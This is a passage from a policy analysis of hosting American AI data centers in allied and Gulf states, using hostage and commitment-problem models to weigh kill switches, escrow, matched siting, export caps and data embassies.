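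The rule could also increase what the UAE has at risk. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule removes some mandatory filings with the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States. If this encourages Emirati funds to invest more there, Washington will gain assets to hold as leverage while it loses control over individual chip shipments.

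If G42 became an American company, American investors would own more of the chips in Abu Dhabi, so the United States would lose more by cutting them off and the UAE would gain more by seizing them. American officials would have more legal power over G42's records and directors, but the servers would still be in the UAE, where local managers could defy a foreign owner as Nexperia's did in China. Once the conversion was complete and the department had approved it, the deadline would lose its force.

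### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia began with similar access to the UAE's. In November 2025 its state-backed AI company, Humain, received approval for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, under security conditions similar to G42's. At least some of the chips arrived the following month. But the July rule did not benefit Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs American approval for its purchases.

This leaves Humain much more dependent on Washington's goodwill. It plans to build more than six gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026. At the number of chips per gigawatt in the first approvals, six gigawatts would require about 2.1 million chips, 60 times as many as Humain was allowed to buy in 2025. American officials can ask for something in return each time Humain seeks permission to buy more.

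Just Security doubts that the difference between the two countries can last, and expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek the UAE's terms. If they get them, Washington will have given up the same quiet leverage over several host states. If they don't, Saudi leaders may conclude that a partner's rewards depend more on its friends in Washington than on how well it protects American chips.

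## Would hosting hold a coalition together if one member pulled far ahead in AI?

The UAE negotiated its access to American chips alone. Several proposals from 2026 would use hosted compute to hold together a much larger group of American partners, mostly democracies. That would be harder than the UAE's deal, because the arrangement would have to survive even if the United States developed AI so powerful that it no longer needed its partners.

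### Two arguments for hosting

A 2026 post by the research organization Forethought offers a plan for middle powers, meaning rich, technically advanced countries that do not lead in AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. According to the post, American companies will probably develop superintelligence, or AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. The United States could then become so dominant that other countries would depend on its goodwill.

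Forethought advises middle powers to bargain while the United States still needs their help against China. These countries supply advanced chips and the machines that make them, as well as diplomatic and military support. In return, Forethought says, they should ask for the best AI models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and for comparable access for their armed forces. To make refusal harmful to the United States, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far from what politicians would consider today.

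Hosting would make an American promise of access harder to break. A middle power would help a leading developer build a secure data center on its territory, and the developer would guarantee access to its models. Leicht (2026), in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, explains that the host could enforce the contract by shutting down the data center if the developer stopped supplying its latest model. This power would reduce the host's need to build expensive models of its own in case it lost access.

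Developers might accept because they also have reason to fear their own government. Leicht wrote just after the US defense secretary announced, during a dispute with Anthropic, that he would declare the company a supply chain risk and bar it from defense contracts. A developer with data centers in several countries is less exposed to any one government.

Forethought thinks that access to AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates most of its value only when combined with factories, skilled staff and established customers, and most of these are outside the United States. If several developers competed on price, much of the gain would go to the businesses using AI. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think middle powers can win the race to adapt the best AI to government and business. Wide use strengthens a country's bargaining position by giving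 American developers more customers to lose, but weakens it by making a cutoff more painful for that country.

Forethought proposes that, at a later stage, allies demand kill switches on data centers inside the United States. If Washington cut off their access to AI, the allies could destroy the machines that ran it. Compute inside the United States would then be a hostage too, along with the small share it places abroad.

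Phillips-Robins and colleagues start from the premise that the United States can't host all AI computing alone. They cite a forecast that AI data centers will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, whereas the US grid added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady capacity between 2000 and 2023. Local opposition is growing, and some customers need compute in their own country. The Gulf can't fill the gap by itself. Running 100 gigawatts nonstop would take almost 880 terawatt-hours a year, and the Gulf states generated just over 800 for all purposes in 2023.

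Other democracies could supply much of what is missing. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate and Australia has sunshine. Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chipmaking equipment. Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main sovereign fund. Spreading data centers across these countries would reduce the damage from losing any one site, and might reduce local backlash. Phillips-Robins and colleagues favor a loose network, perhaps with jointly negotiated export rules that steer chips towards members.

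They give good reasons for countries to join, but they say less about what would keep the strongest member in. They expect Washington to value its partners because no amount of American investment could quickly replace what those partners make. That may be true now, but very capable AI could speed up the design of new factories, chips and machine tools, making the partners easier to replace.

Allies also host far too little AI compute today for the threat of switching it off to give them much leverage. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

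### Why a sincere promise may not last

A promise is less credible if whoever makes it will later be strong enough to break it with little harm to themselves. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) are the standard accounts of how this power shift problem can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off.

In a simple example, two countries share something worth 10 a year for two years. A war would cost each of them 2, and the winner would take everything from then on. The declining country would win 70% of the time this year but only 20% of the time next year. Fighting now is worth 12 to it (70% of 20, minus 2). Fighting next year would be worth nothing (20% of 10, minus 2), so the rising country would then have no reason to give it anything. Even if the declining country received the whole 10 this year, it would do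 better to fight now.

Peace could still leave both countries better off. If the declining country got 13 over the two years and the rising country got 7, each would have more than it could expect from war. But the rising country would have to hand over 3 next year, when nothing would force it to. A hostage could solve this problem. If the rising country had left something worth more than 3 where its partner could destroy it, it would rather hand over the 3 than lose the hostage.

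Allies are unlikely to go to war over access to AI, but like a state that fights early, they could use their leverage while it still works. A country that expected Washington to abandon it in three years might stop selling chipmaking equipment to American allies now, or move closer to China.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the power shift problem to advanced AI. They worry that America's adversaries might attack if they believed AI would soon let the United States threaten their survival, and ask how Washington could convince those adversaries that it would hold back. One difficulty is that AI could make the United States so rich that a penalty that looks enormous today would seem trivial. Patell and Guest suggest chips held in another jurisdiction as one possible form of collateral, but the same difficulty applies to those.

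In their model, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if V ≤ m, where V is the gain it would expect from breaking the promise and m is the penalty for doing so. This is similar to the earlier condition for keeping a promise, except that it leaves out the value of other dealings and V now refers to a future in which the United States is much stronger.

Patell and Guest also show why spending money in advance proves little. A government that planned to break its promise would be just as willing to pay, because it needs its partners to stay calm until it is strong enough. By this reasoning, the billions that Americans spend on a foreign data center are almost no evidence of how the United States will behave. The better evidence is how much it would still lose on the day it broke the promise.

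### How long could a cluster secure the promise?

A cluster loses value as its chips age, while the gain from breaking a promise to the host country may grow as American AI pulls ahead. Suppose a cluster in an allied country is worth 10 to the United States, and breaking the promise by cutting the ally off would at first gain the United States 1. The cluster loses value at a continuous rate of 25% a year, so it is worth 7.8 after one year and 6.1 after two. If the gain doubles every year, it reaches 2 and then 4. The gain equals the cluster's value after about 2.4 years, and from then on the United States does better by breaking its promise.

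The general formula is

T = ln(H/G) / (d + k)

where T is the time until the promise fails, H is the hostage's starting value, G is the starting gain, d is the rate at which the hostage loses value and k is the rate at which the gain grows. A gain that doubles every year has a k of 0.69. If it doubles every four months, k is 2.08 and the promise fails after about one year.

| Change to the example | Gain doubles yearly | Gain doubles every four months |
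|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New chips keep the cluster's value at 10 | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| The cluster starts twice as large | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| The hostage starts eight times as large | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| The cluster grows so that its value doubles yearly | Never fails | 1.7 years |
| The gain starts three times as large | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |

How long the hostage can secure the promise depends much more on the speed of AI progress than on the hostage's size. Doubling the cluster extends that time by almost nine months if the gain from breaking the promise doubles yearly, and by less than four months if the gain grows three times as fast. The hostage can secure the promise indefinitely only if it grows at least as quickly as the gain.

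The row with a hostage eight times as large shows roughly what kill switches would add. American-operated clusters abroad are probably about an eighth of the compute that American law might reach, so a threat to all of that compute would be about eight times as large. Even this larger threat would last less than two years in the faster case, unless American compute kept growing in the meantime.

The example leaves out several things that could make the promise last longer. It gives no value to trade, military bases or other dealings with the ally. It also assumes that an old chip only loses value, although better models could let it do more valuable work. The gain from cutting off Belgium may also stop growing, because once the United States was far ahead, doing so might add very little to its power.

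Other omissions also make the estimate too hopeful. The gain could jump after a breakthrough, leaving the host no time to react. A much stronger United States might be able to protect the cluster or take it back by force, and the cluster would then stop working as a hostage just when the host needed it. Each side might also act early. If the host expected the promise to fail in the third year, it might use its leverage in the second, and the United States, expecting that, might act in the first.

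A time-limited promise may be more realistic. Forethought suggests that the United States could bind itself for two years, to get allies through the most rapid period of AI progress. After that, the allies' role in making chips might again give them enough leverage. A hostage could last that long in the slower case, but in the faster case only if it was very large.

### When the government's aims change

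Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the type shift problem. Theories of signalling usually assume that a government's aims stay the same, but elections replace leaders, and leaders who stay in office may want more once they have more power. A partner could believe everything an American president said and still doubt the next president.

In this model, the weaker state holds back only if p ≤ c/V, where p is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c is what the weaker state would lose by acting early, and V is now what it would lose if betrayed. An ally that would lose 1 by acting early and 10 if betrayed could tolerate a risk of up to 10%. If there was a 5% chance each year that American aims would change, the cumulative risk would pass that limit in the third year, even if nothing had gone wrong by then.

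A hostage can also stop deterring a government sooner if that government's aims change. In the timing example, a new government that valued dominance three times as highly would break the promise after about 1.3 years instead of 2.4. And a hostage won't restrain leaders who don't consider what they would lose. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that economic ties can't truly bind an administration as volatile as the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, apparently with little thought for the effect on allies.

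Forethought's fallback is for middle powers to demand that American superintelligence be designed to refuse to help attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The US government would then no longer decide whether to use it against them. Patell and Guest find serious obstacles to similar guarantees. Users can often get around a model's refusals. Allies would also have to verify that the United States had no secret model without the restriction, and that the approved model would not help build an unrestricted successor.

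Forethought concedes that a binding version would require the United States to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. That would be a far greater sacrifice than keeping some chips in Norway. A weaker version, in which models are trained to respect other countries' sovereignty, would be easier to adopt but also easier to undo.

But partners may not need complete certainty. Patell and Guest think restraint is much easier to demonstrate if other countries doubt that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage, or that it would want to abuse one. A moderate hostage could then be enough to stop an ally from changing sides. Hosting therefore looks most useful while American dominance is still only a possibility, and least useful after the United States becomes dominant.

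### Sabotage without consent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to threaten one another's data centers even without any agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, or to losing control of its AI, the others would sabotage its project. That threat should discourage any state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

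A rival would first spy on the developer, and could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. It could escalate to more open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations or, in an extreme case, missile strikes on the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent all this. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

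Both this plan and hosting depend on data centers staying vulnerable. With hosting, the owner state chooses how much of its compute to expose and to which states, and the host can act without leaving its own territory. If Norway cut the power to a data center it hosted for an ally, that would be a hostile act, but it would be reversible and kill nobody, whereas a missile strike on a data center in Texas would be an act of war.

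The threat of sabotage deals with the power shift problem better than hosting does, because it applies to the leading project wherever that project is. The project itself is the hostage, so the hostage becomes more valuable as the project does. A hosted cluster, by contrast, might only answer customers' questions while the developer trained its best model at home. The host could then cause a commercial loss but could not stop the United States from pulling ahead.

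On the other hand, sabotage requires a rival to know when a project has become dangerous, which may be hard to tell from outside, while a host can easily see whether it still has access to the models in its contract. Sabotage also suits China better than American allies, since few of them could attack American data centers and most rely on American forces for their defense. Neither sabotage nor the host's threat would work forever, because the owner of a lost cluster can buy more chips and move its most important work to the clusters it still has.

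Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, since a state whose project was safe from attack could ignore the threat. Under hosting, by contrast, the host should protect its clusters from third countries, as the UAE is trying to do after Iran's attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which several states would control. These would make sabotage more like hosting, because every side would have agreed to them. Forethought's kill switches are a version of this idea for allies.

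### Should middle powers build their own models?

If no hostage can bind a dominant United States, middle powers might try to avoid depending on it. In May 2026, Leicht predicted in *Threading the Needle*, a blog on AI politics, that access to the best AI would soon be scarce and selective. The June order led Leicht to work out what real independence would take. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that an allied project that could match the leading American developers would cost about $500 billion over four years.

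The argument assumes that the best AI is so much better than the rest that a country without it is economically and militarily at risk, and that access provided by the United States is too unreliable to depend on. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, says a dominant power might then want another country's land, a military base or a resource, and a country without economic leverage could do little to resist.

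Leicht's estimates add up as follows.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American developers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centers are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
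| American AI agents to help with early research | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

By Leicht's own rough estimates, the project would need about three million advanced chips and five to six gigawatts of power, similar to the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi, and might produce a leading model about two years after launch. In the timing example, that would be just soon enough if the gain from abandoning an ally doubled every year, and about a year too late if it doubled every four months.

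A coalition seeking independence would also depend heavily on the United States at first, because its chips would be American-designed and Washington could block them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," under which the coalition would respond to a chip cutoff by withholding the machines and materials that American chip companies need. This is another mutual hostage, with chipmaking equipment in place of a data center. Nvidia would have a strong interest in preventing a break and might lobby Washington on the project's behalf.

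Leicht argues that a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the leaders would not solve the problem. If American models remained available, a country would do better to buy them. If the United States kept its best models secret, a follower would have trouble copying them and might fall further behind. Leicht's view seems too strict, because a slightly weaker model would still soften the effect of a cutoff.

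Leicht does not expect the large project to happen, because governments would have to stake their finances on something most of them still regard as speculative. For now, Leicht thinks the best available course is access deals, foreign investment and closer ties with American developers, and that the project is the only real alternative if those fail.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more hopeful, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as earlier multinational successes. Neither had to catch up with competitors growing as fast as today's AI companies. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* (2026) forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to that amount. Leicht's project would average about $125 billion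 a year, less than a fifth as much. A project with few customers needs much less compute than five companies that serve the world, so the comparison doesn't rule out Leicht's project, but it does show that the project would have little room for delays.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that middle powers should first pool the leverage they already have. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. South Korea makes high-speed memory, Japan makes other chip equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. Together they could demand access to American AI. If the United States broke up this coalition with separate offers to its members, it could have broken up Leicht's project the same way, and the members would have learned this before spending $500 billion.

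This argument is persuasive on cost. If pooled leverage had even a one-in-four chance of making the project unnecessary, trying it first would save $125 billion on average, not counting the effects of delay. But delay could hurt Leicht's project, because it relies on researchers bringing knowledge from American companies, which are becoming more secretive. Both plans would also use the same leverage. If a coalition threatened to withhold chipmaking machines to get access to models, Washington would have more reason to find other suppliers, and the threat would be weaker when the project needed it.

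### Would several hosts act together?

According to guywj, ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. Washington could respond in too many other areas, including security, finance and trade. A single country that hosted one large cluster would face the same imbalance.

Several hosts could in principle protect one another. Suppose five allies each host a cluster worth 4 to the United States, and Washington would gain 6 by cutting one of them off. That ally can't deter Washington alone, because Washington would lose only 4 if the ally switched off its cluster. If one other host promised to switch off its cluster too, Washington would lose 8 and would have reason to keep its word. But the second host might lose American models worth 5 to it in a dispute that was not its own, and Washington could offer it extra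 chips to stay out.

Pressure on selected members is more dangerous to a coalition than a cutoff that hits everyone. The June order affected every foreign customer and gave them all the same complaint. An order against only one country would leave the others with something to lose by helping it. A reader of the Forethought post asked whether middle powers would stay a bloc or make separate deals with the United States if only some of them had much compute. The countries able to make the strongest threats would probably also be offered the best deals.

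Leicht takes this danger seriously in both essays. *The Moonshot* gives the example of the United States offering Britain large data centers and an exemption from export controls, an offer Leicht doubts Britain would refuse. Leicht would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia, and does not count on Britain, Japan or South Korea. Members would in effect give hostages to one another by committing most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

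The gains from hosting are uneven too. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht points out that every member of a coalition would contribute, but only the countries with data centers would collect the taxes and hold the immediate leverage. The members would need a way to share both, which could be difficult because a government can transfer tax revenue to its partners more easily than it can give them control of its power stations.

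Leicht compares the hosts to OPEC, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues do, and suggests that taking 10% of the world's inference compute offline could push up prices everywhere. But an oil exporter that cuts production earns more on each barrel it still sells, while a host that switches off an American cluster usually doesn't own what the cluster produces. Higher prices would mainly benefit operators with working data centers elsewhere. The host might also lose the next data center to a neighbor. Hosts would therefore find it harder than oil exporters to keep up a joint cutoff, unless they owned a large share of the chips.

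A coalition that solved these problems could use its leverage for more than defense. In the example, the five hosts together could threaten a loss of 20, whether the United States had broken a promise or they just wanted better terms. Fearing this, the United States might place less compute abroad. To prevent that, the hosts would have to tie their joint response to a specific breach, such as the withdrawal of agreed access, and convince the United States that they would not use it for anything else.

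### Would kill switches make a crisis more dangerous?

Allied kill switches would avoid some of hosting's weaknesses. They would cover data centers inside the United States and might be less likely than a missile strike to start a war. But a switch that destroys data centers is too drastic for most disputes. An ally would be unlikely to use it over a brief interruption like the one in June or a month's delay to a new model.

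In a serious crisis, the switch could encourage each side to act first. If American engineers were about to disable it, the allies would have to use it immediately or lose it. If the allies seemed to be preparing to use it, Washington would have reason to disable it at once or seize whoever controlled it. Schelling saw the same danger in missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. The pressure would be greatest as the United States was pulling ahead, because the allies would then have the most to fear and the least time to check their information.

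An automatic switch would make the threat more believable, because no frightened ally would have to decide whether to carry it out. Patell and Guest discuss a related mechanism that would lock or damage important American systems if it detected an American first strike. They warn about false alarms and about adversaries who might forge the evidence that triggers it. China, for example, could gain enormously if forged evidence caused the allies' switch to destroy American data centers. The risk of an accidental false alarm also accumulates over time. A system that ran one check a month, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would have about a 30% chance of at least one in three years.

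A delay could give people time to stop the process. Patell and Guest compare their mechanism to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint started a countdown and UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A delay reduces the danger of an accident, but it also gives a much stronger state time to disable the switch. A temporary shutdown would be safer than destruction because the two sides could still undo a mistake, just as cutting a host's electricity is safer than wrecking its servers.

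The United States would also have to agree to this, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such a limit on its sovereignty today. It would be most willing while it still needed foreign chips and allies against China, but superintelligence might then seem too remote to justify the risk. Once the danger was obvious to everyone, the allies might have little left to offer in return.

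## Which terms would make the exchange safer?

Most terms that could make a hosting deal more stable are less drastic than a kill switch. A useful term widens the range of cluster values in which both promises hold. In the earlier worked example, that range is 5 to 12.5. The owner state would gain 5 by cutting off the host, while the host would gain 1 plus 40% of the cluster's value by seizing it, but lose 6.

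### Building in each other's territory

With matched siting, each country builds a cluster in the other's territory. The owner state then holds a cluster that belongs to the host, in addition to controlling the supply of next year's chips. The closest real example is the UAE's promise to invest in American data centers.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department considered asking the same of other countries. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis described a draft rule that might have required countries wanting 200,000 or more chips to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees. The department withdrew the draft about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

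Suppose the host in the worked example builds a cluster worth 5 in the United States. It now has 11 to lose instead of 6, so it stays loyal until the cluster on its own soil is worth 25. But the United States has the engineers and customers to run a seized cluster at close to full value. If it could use all 5, it would gain 10 by breaking its promise, so only a cluster worth at least 10 in the host country would restrain it. Building in both countries therefore moves the safe range for the host-country cluster from 5–12.5 to 10–25. The higher range suits large campuses, but the two sites need to grow together. If the cluster in the United States is finished first, the United States has a reason to break its promise until the one in the host country is worth 10.

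War can also make the two hostages unequal, because Iranian missiles can reach Abu Dhabi but not Texas. A share in an American data center is a weaker hostage than a site that runs the host's own public services, but few governments would want to put those services within reach of the state they are trying to restrain.

### Delivering chips in instalments

Spreading the investment over instalments gives each side future gains to wait for, as in Thomas and Worrall's model. It can also smooth out the effect of ageing chips. In the earlier example, the operator replaced all the equipment at once every four years, which gave the owner state a reason to cut off the host after two and a half years.

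Suppose the operator replaces a quarter of the equipment each year instead. Just after a delivery, the four batches are worth 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 5. Just before the next delivery, they are worth 3. The building and power equipment add 2, so the cluster is always worth between 5 and 7, and both promises hold all year. But the operator has to run several generations of chips side by side, which is easier for inference than for large training runs, which work best on identical chips.

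A government can also make each delivery depend on the buyer's conduct, as Washington did with its early licences for the UAE. The March draft would have extended this practice worldwide. Even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from forming a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and buyers of up to 200,000 might have had to accept visits from American officials. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that such broad requirements raised concerns about the administration using them as leverage over allies. Using them that way would recreate the problem Pauly describes, in which a state that meets one demand can still expect punishment over another.

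War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) proposes writing "automatic snapbacks" into contracts with Gulf partners. A host's computing quota would shrink if a banned supplier, employee or country gained access to the system, and would return to its earlier level once the repair was verified. A partial penalty with clear terms for lifting it is more believable than a total ban on chips, and more reassuring to a host that intends to comply. But the proposal penalizes only the host. A more balanced contract would also release the host from some of its obligations, such as a ban on Chinese equipment, if American deliveries were late without good reason.

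A computing site can grow in small steps to a size nobody approved. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, imagines a Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips that adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change seems to comply with the rules, but American officials never review the much larger site that results. Expansion in instalments therefore needs a new review whenever the site's total size passes certain thresholds.

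In 2024, the United States opened its Validated End User program to foreign data centers, offering easier access to chips in return for security commitments. One researcher told Transformer that the program could lead to a "chips-for-peace" system of international AI governance. But as of October 2025, Chavez had found no sign that any Gulf company had joined, perhaps because the requirements were too strict or because governments preferred to negotiate their own deals.

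### Limiting how much one host may hold

The most detailed attempt to limit foreign exposure was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft could apply for blanket permission to install chips in most countries without a separate licence for each project (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In return, they had to meet three percentage requirements, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The table applies these requirements to an American company with a million advanced chips.

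| Location | Share of the company's chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and close allies together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

A company that obeyed these limits could lose every chip in the UAE and still have 93% of its computing power. If it had been using no more than 93% of its chips, it might not have to turn away any work. At least four hosts outside the allied group would have to act together to take a quarter of its chips offline.

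The rule placed no such limit on close allies. An American company could have put half its chips in Norway, which makes sense only if allies never use their leverage. The percentages also applied to the chips each company owned, so a developer that rented its chips could still have trained its best model entirely in one foreign country. Local firms could have bought chips under a separate national quota, and officials would have refused further licences once a country had used it up.

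Another weakness of percentages is that they limit how badly a seizure can hurt the company but not how much the host can gain from it. In the worked example, if a company's chips are worth 100, a host with 7% of them would gain 3.8 by seizing its share and lose 6. If the company doubles in size, the same 7% is worth 14, and the host would gain 6.6. The rule also set no minimum, although a very small cluster gives the owner state little reason to keep its word.

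These caps never restrained anyone in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and partner countries had complained that nobody explained why they faced tighter restrictions than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it.

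The November rule controls who uses the chips instead of how many a country holds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the requirement applies worldwide, it should also cover the Emirati buyers that the July rule exempted from ordinary licences. The bureau says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower export status, so a host state's conduct now affects its supplies.

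A government could also limit the kind of work a foreign site does. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting how much data can pass between small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could still run models for users, but it could not efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Their proposal was meant for arms-control-style agreements, but at a hosted site it would keep a developer's most valuable training runs at home while the host still received AI services. A host that wants to train its own models would probably reject it.

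### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, with some of the legal protection of an embassy. Estonia feared losing its digital records in a cyberattack or an invasion, and in 2017 it signed the first data embassy agreement, with Luxembourg. It keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data center there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and its courts cannot order a search or seizure.

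This kind of immunity would remove the host's legal excuses for interfering with an AI cluster. The host could not send inspectors to look for fire-safety violations or have a court order the operator to hand over data. That would help most against slow pressure that a government can deny, but it would not stop the host from cutting off the electricity. Luxembourg also has little to gain from seizing Estonia's land register, whereas a new AI cluster would be worth billions to whoever seized it.

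Bahrain tried a related idea in 2018, when it passed a law that makes data that foreign customers store in its data centers subject to the law of the customer's own country. The law binds only Bahrain, and it could not protect Amazon's data centers there from Iranian missiles.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have proposed "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in the host country under their own national laws. Saudi Arabia published a draft law to allow this, the Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. *If Compute is the New Oil*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS on the eve of the 2026 war, still described both countries' plans as proposals. Their immediate purpose is to attract customers, but they could also make a host more careful, because seizing a data center would offend every country with data there.

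Giving an AI cluster the same immunity as an embassy would go too far. Under the Vienna Convention, a host must respect an embassy's premises even after the two countries break off relations. If the same rule protected a cluster, the United States could stop all chip shipments and the host would have no legal right to touch the machines. An immunity that lapsed after an unjustified cutoff would let the host act against the machines in response.

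### Treaties, arbitration and insurance

A typical investment treaty lets a foreign company take the host government to international arbitration if the government seizes the company's property without fair compensation. The United States has such a treaty with Bahrain, but not with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American operator in Abu Dhabi has to rely mainly on its contracts.

Microsoft negotiated an unusually strong agreement with G42 when it invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Chavez describes it as a deal between the two companies, which both governments helped to shape. G42 agreed to keep out Chinese customers, and a joint committee is meant to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. But the agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, and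 Stargate UAE had no equivalent when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

Arbitration makes a seizure more expensive, provided the winner can collect the award. Former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won $50 billion from Russia in 2014 and spent the following decade trying to collect it from Russian assets abroad. The UAE has far more investments than Russia in countries whose courts enforce such awards, so the threat of arbitration would be a stronger deterrent to the UAE.

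Arbitration protects the host much less than the owner. If Washington cut off an Emirati company's chip supply, the company would struggle to bring a claim, because the cutoff would not take away any investment it had in the United States. American investment treaties also usually let each government decide for itself what its essential security requires.

Political-risk insurance pays a company if a government seizes its property or a war destroys it. It makes more foreign projects possible, but it doesn't give the host any reason not to seize the property. It may also make the owner state more willing to provoke a seizure, as the insurance on leased aircraft may have done when Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia.

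Insurance sold by the owner's government would give that government, and not just a private company, a financial stake in the data center. The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency, already insures some American projects abroad against expropriation. If it insured a data center, taxpayers would bear part of the loss from a seizure, and an administration would have to consider that cost before it cut off the host.

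### Escrow

In escrow, an independent third party holds something valuable and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. The United States and Iran used it to end the embassy hostage crisis in January 1981, so neither had to act first and trust the other to follow. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria had the money released after confirming that the 52 American captives had left Iran.

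A separate account paid American companies that won claims against Iran before a new tribunal in The Hague. It started with $1 billion from Iranian deposits at banks inside the United States, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. This solved the problem of collecting an award, because a neutral party already held the money.

Escrow has an advantage over matched siting because neither partner can use what the other has deposited. Suppose each government in the worked example deposits 3 with a third party, which destroys the deposit or gives it to charity if its owner breaks the agreement. The owner state would then keep its promise if the cluster were worth as little as 2, and the host would keep its promise if the cluster were worth as much as 20. The safe range widens in both directions because the deposits increase the loss from betrayal without increasing the gain.

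Patell and Guest consider what the United States could deposit to show that it would not abuse very powerful AI. If the deposit were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and break its promise afterward. They therefore favor chips in a country over which the United States has little control. The United States could use the chips remotely for as long as it liked, so they would not need a return date. A powerful United States might try to take the chips back by force, but the holder could destroy them at the first sign of betrayal, so the United States would have to strike two targets at once.

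The deposit would also have to stay large enough to restrain a much richer country. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the American economy grows or, more speculatively, using prized historical artifacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

A third party could also protect the host's supplies. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply and meet its conditions. Iran had no such reserve after its quarrel with France over Eurodif. A reserve of AI chips would soon be out of date, but a neutral body could hold a copy of each new model and release it to the host after an unjustified cutoff. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements in case a supplier goes bankrupt. Developers would resist because each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. Governments do not currently have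 such a scheme with one another for AI models or chips.

### Hardware that needs two keys

From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that neither country could use alone. A British officer's key controlled the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. AI chips could work on the same principle and run only if both states approved.

Shared keys for hosted clusters are still only a proposal, but parts of the technology exist. Some Nvidia chips can already run programs inside a protected area that hides the data from whoever controls the machine. Scher and Thiergart explain that this area could be set to accept only code that both sides have approved. A stronger version would add a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than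 two years and fit it to existing chips. But they warned that current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, and that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

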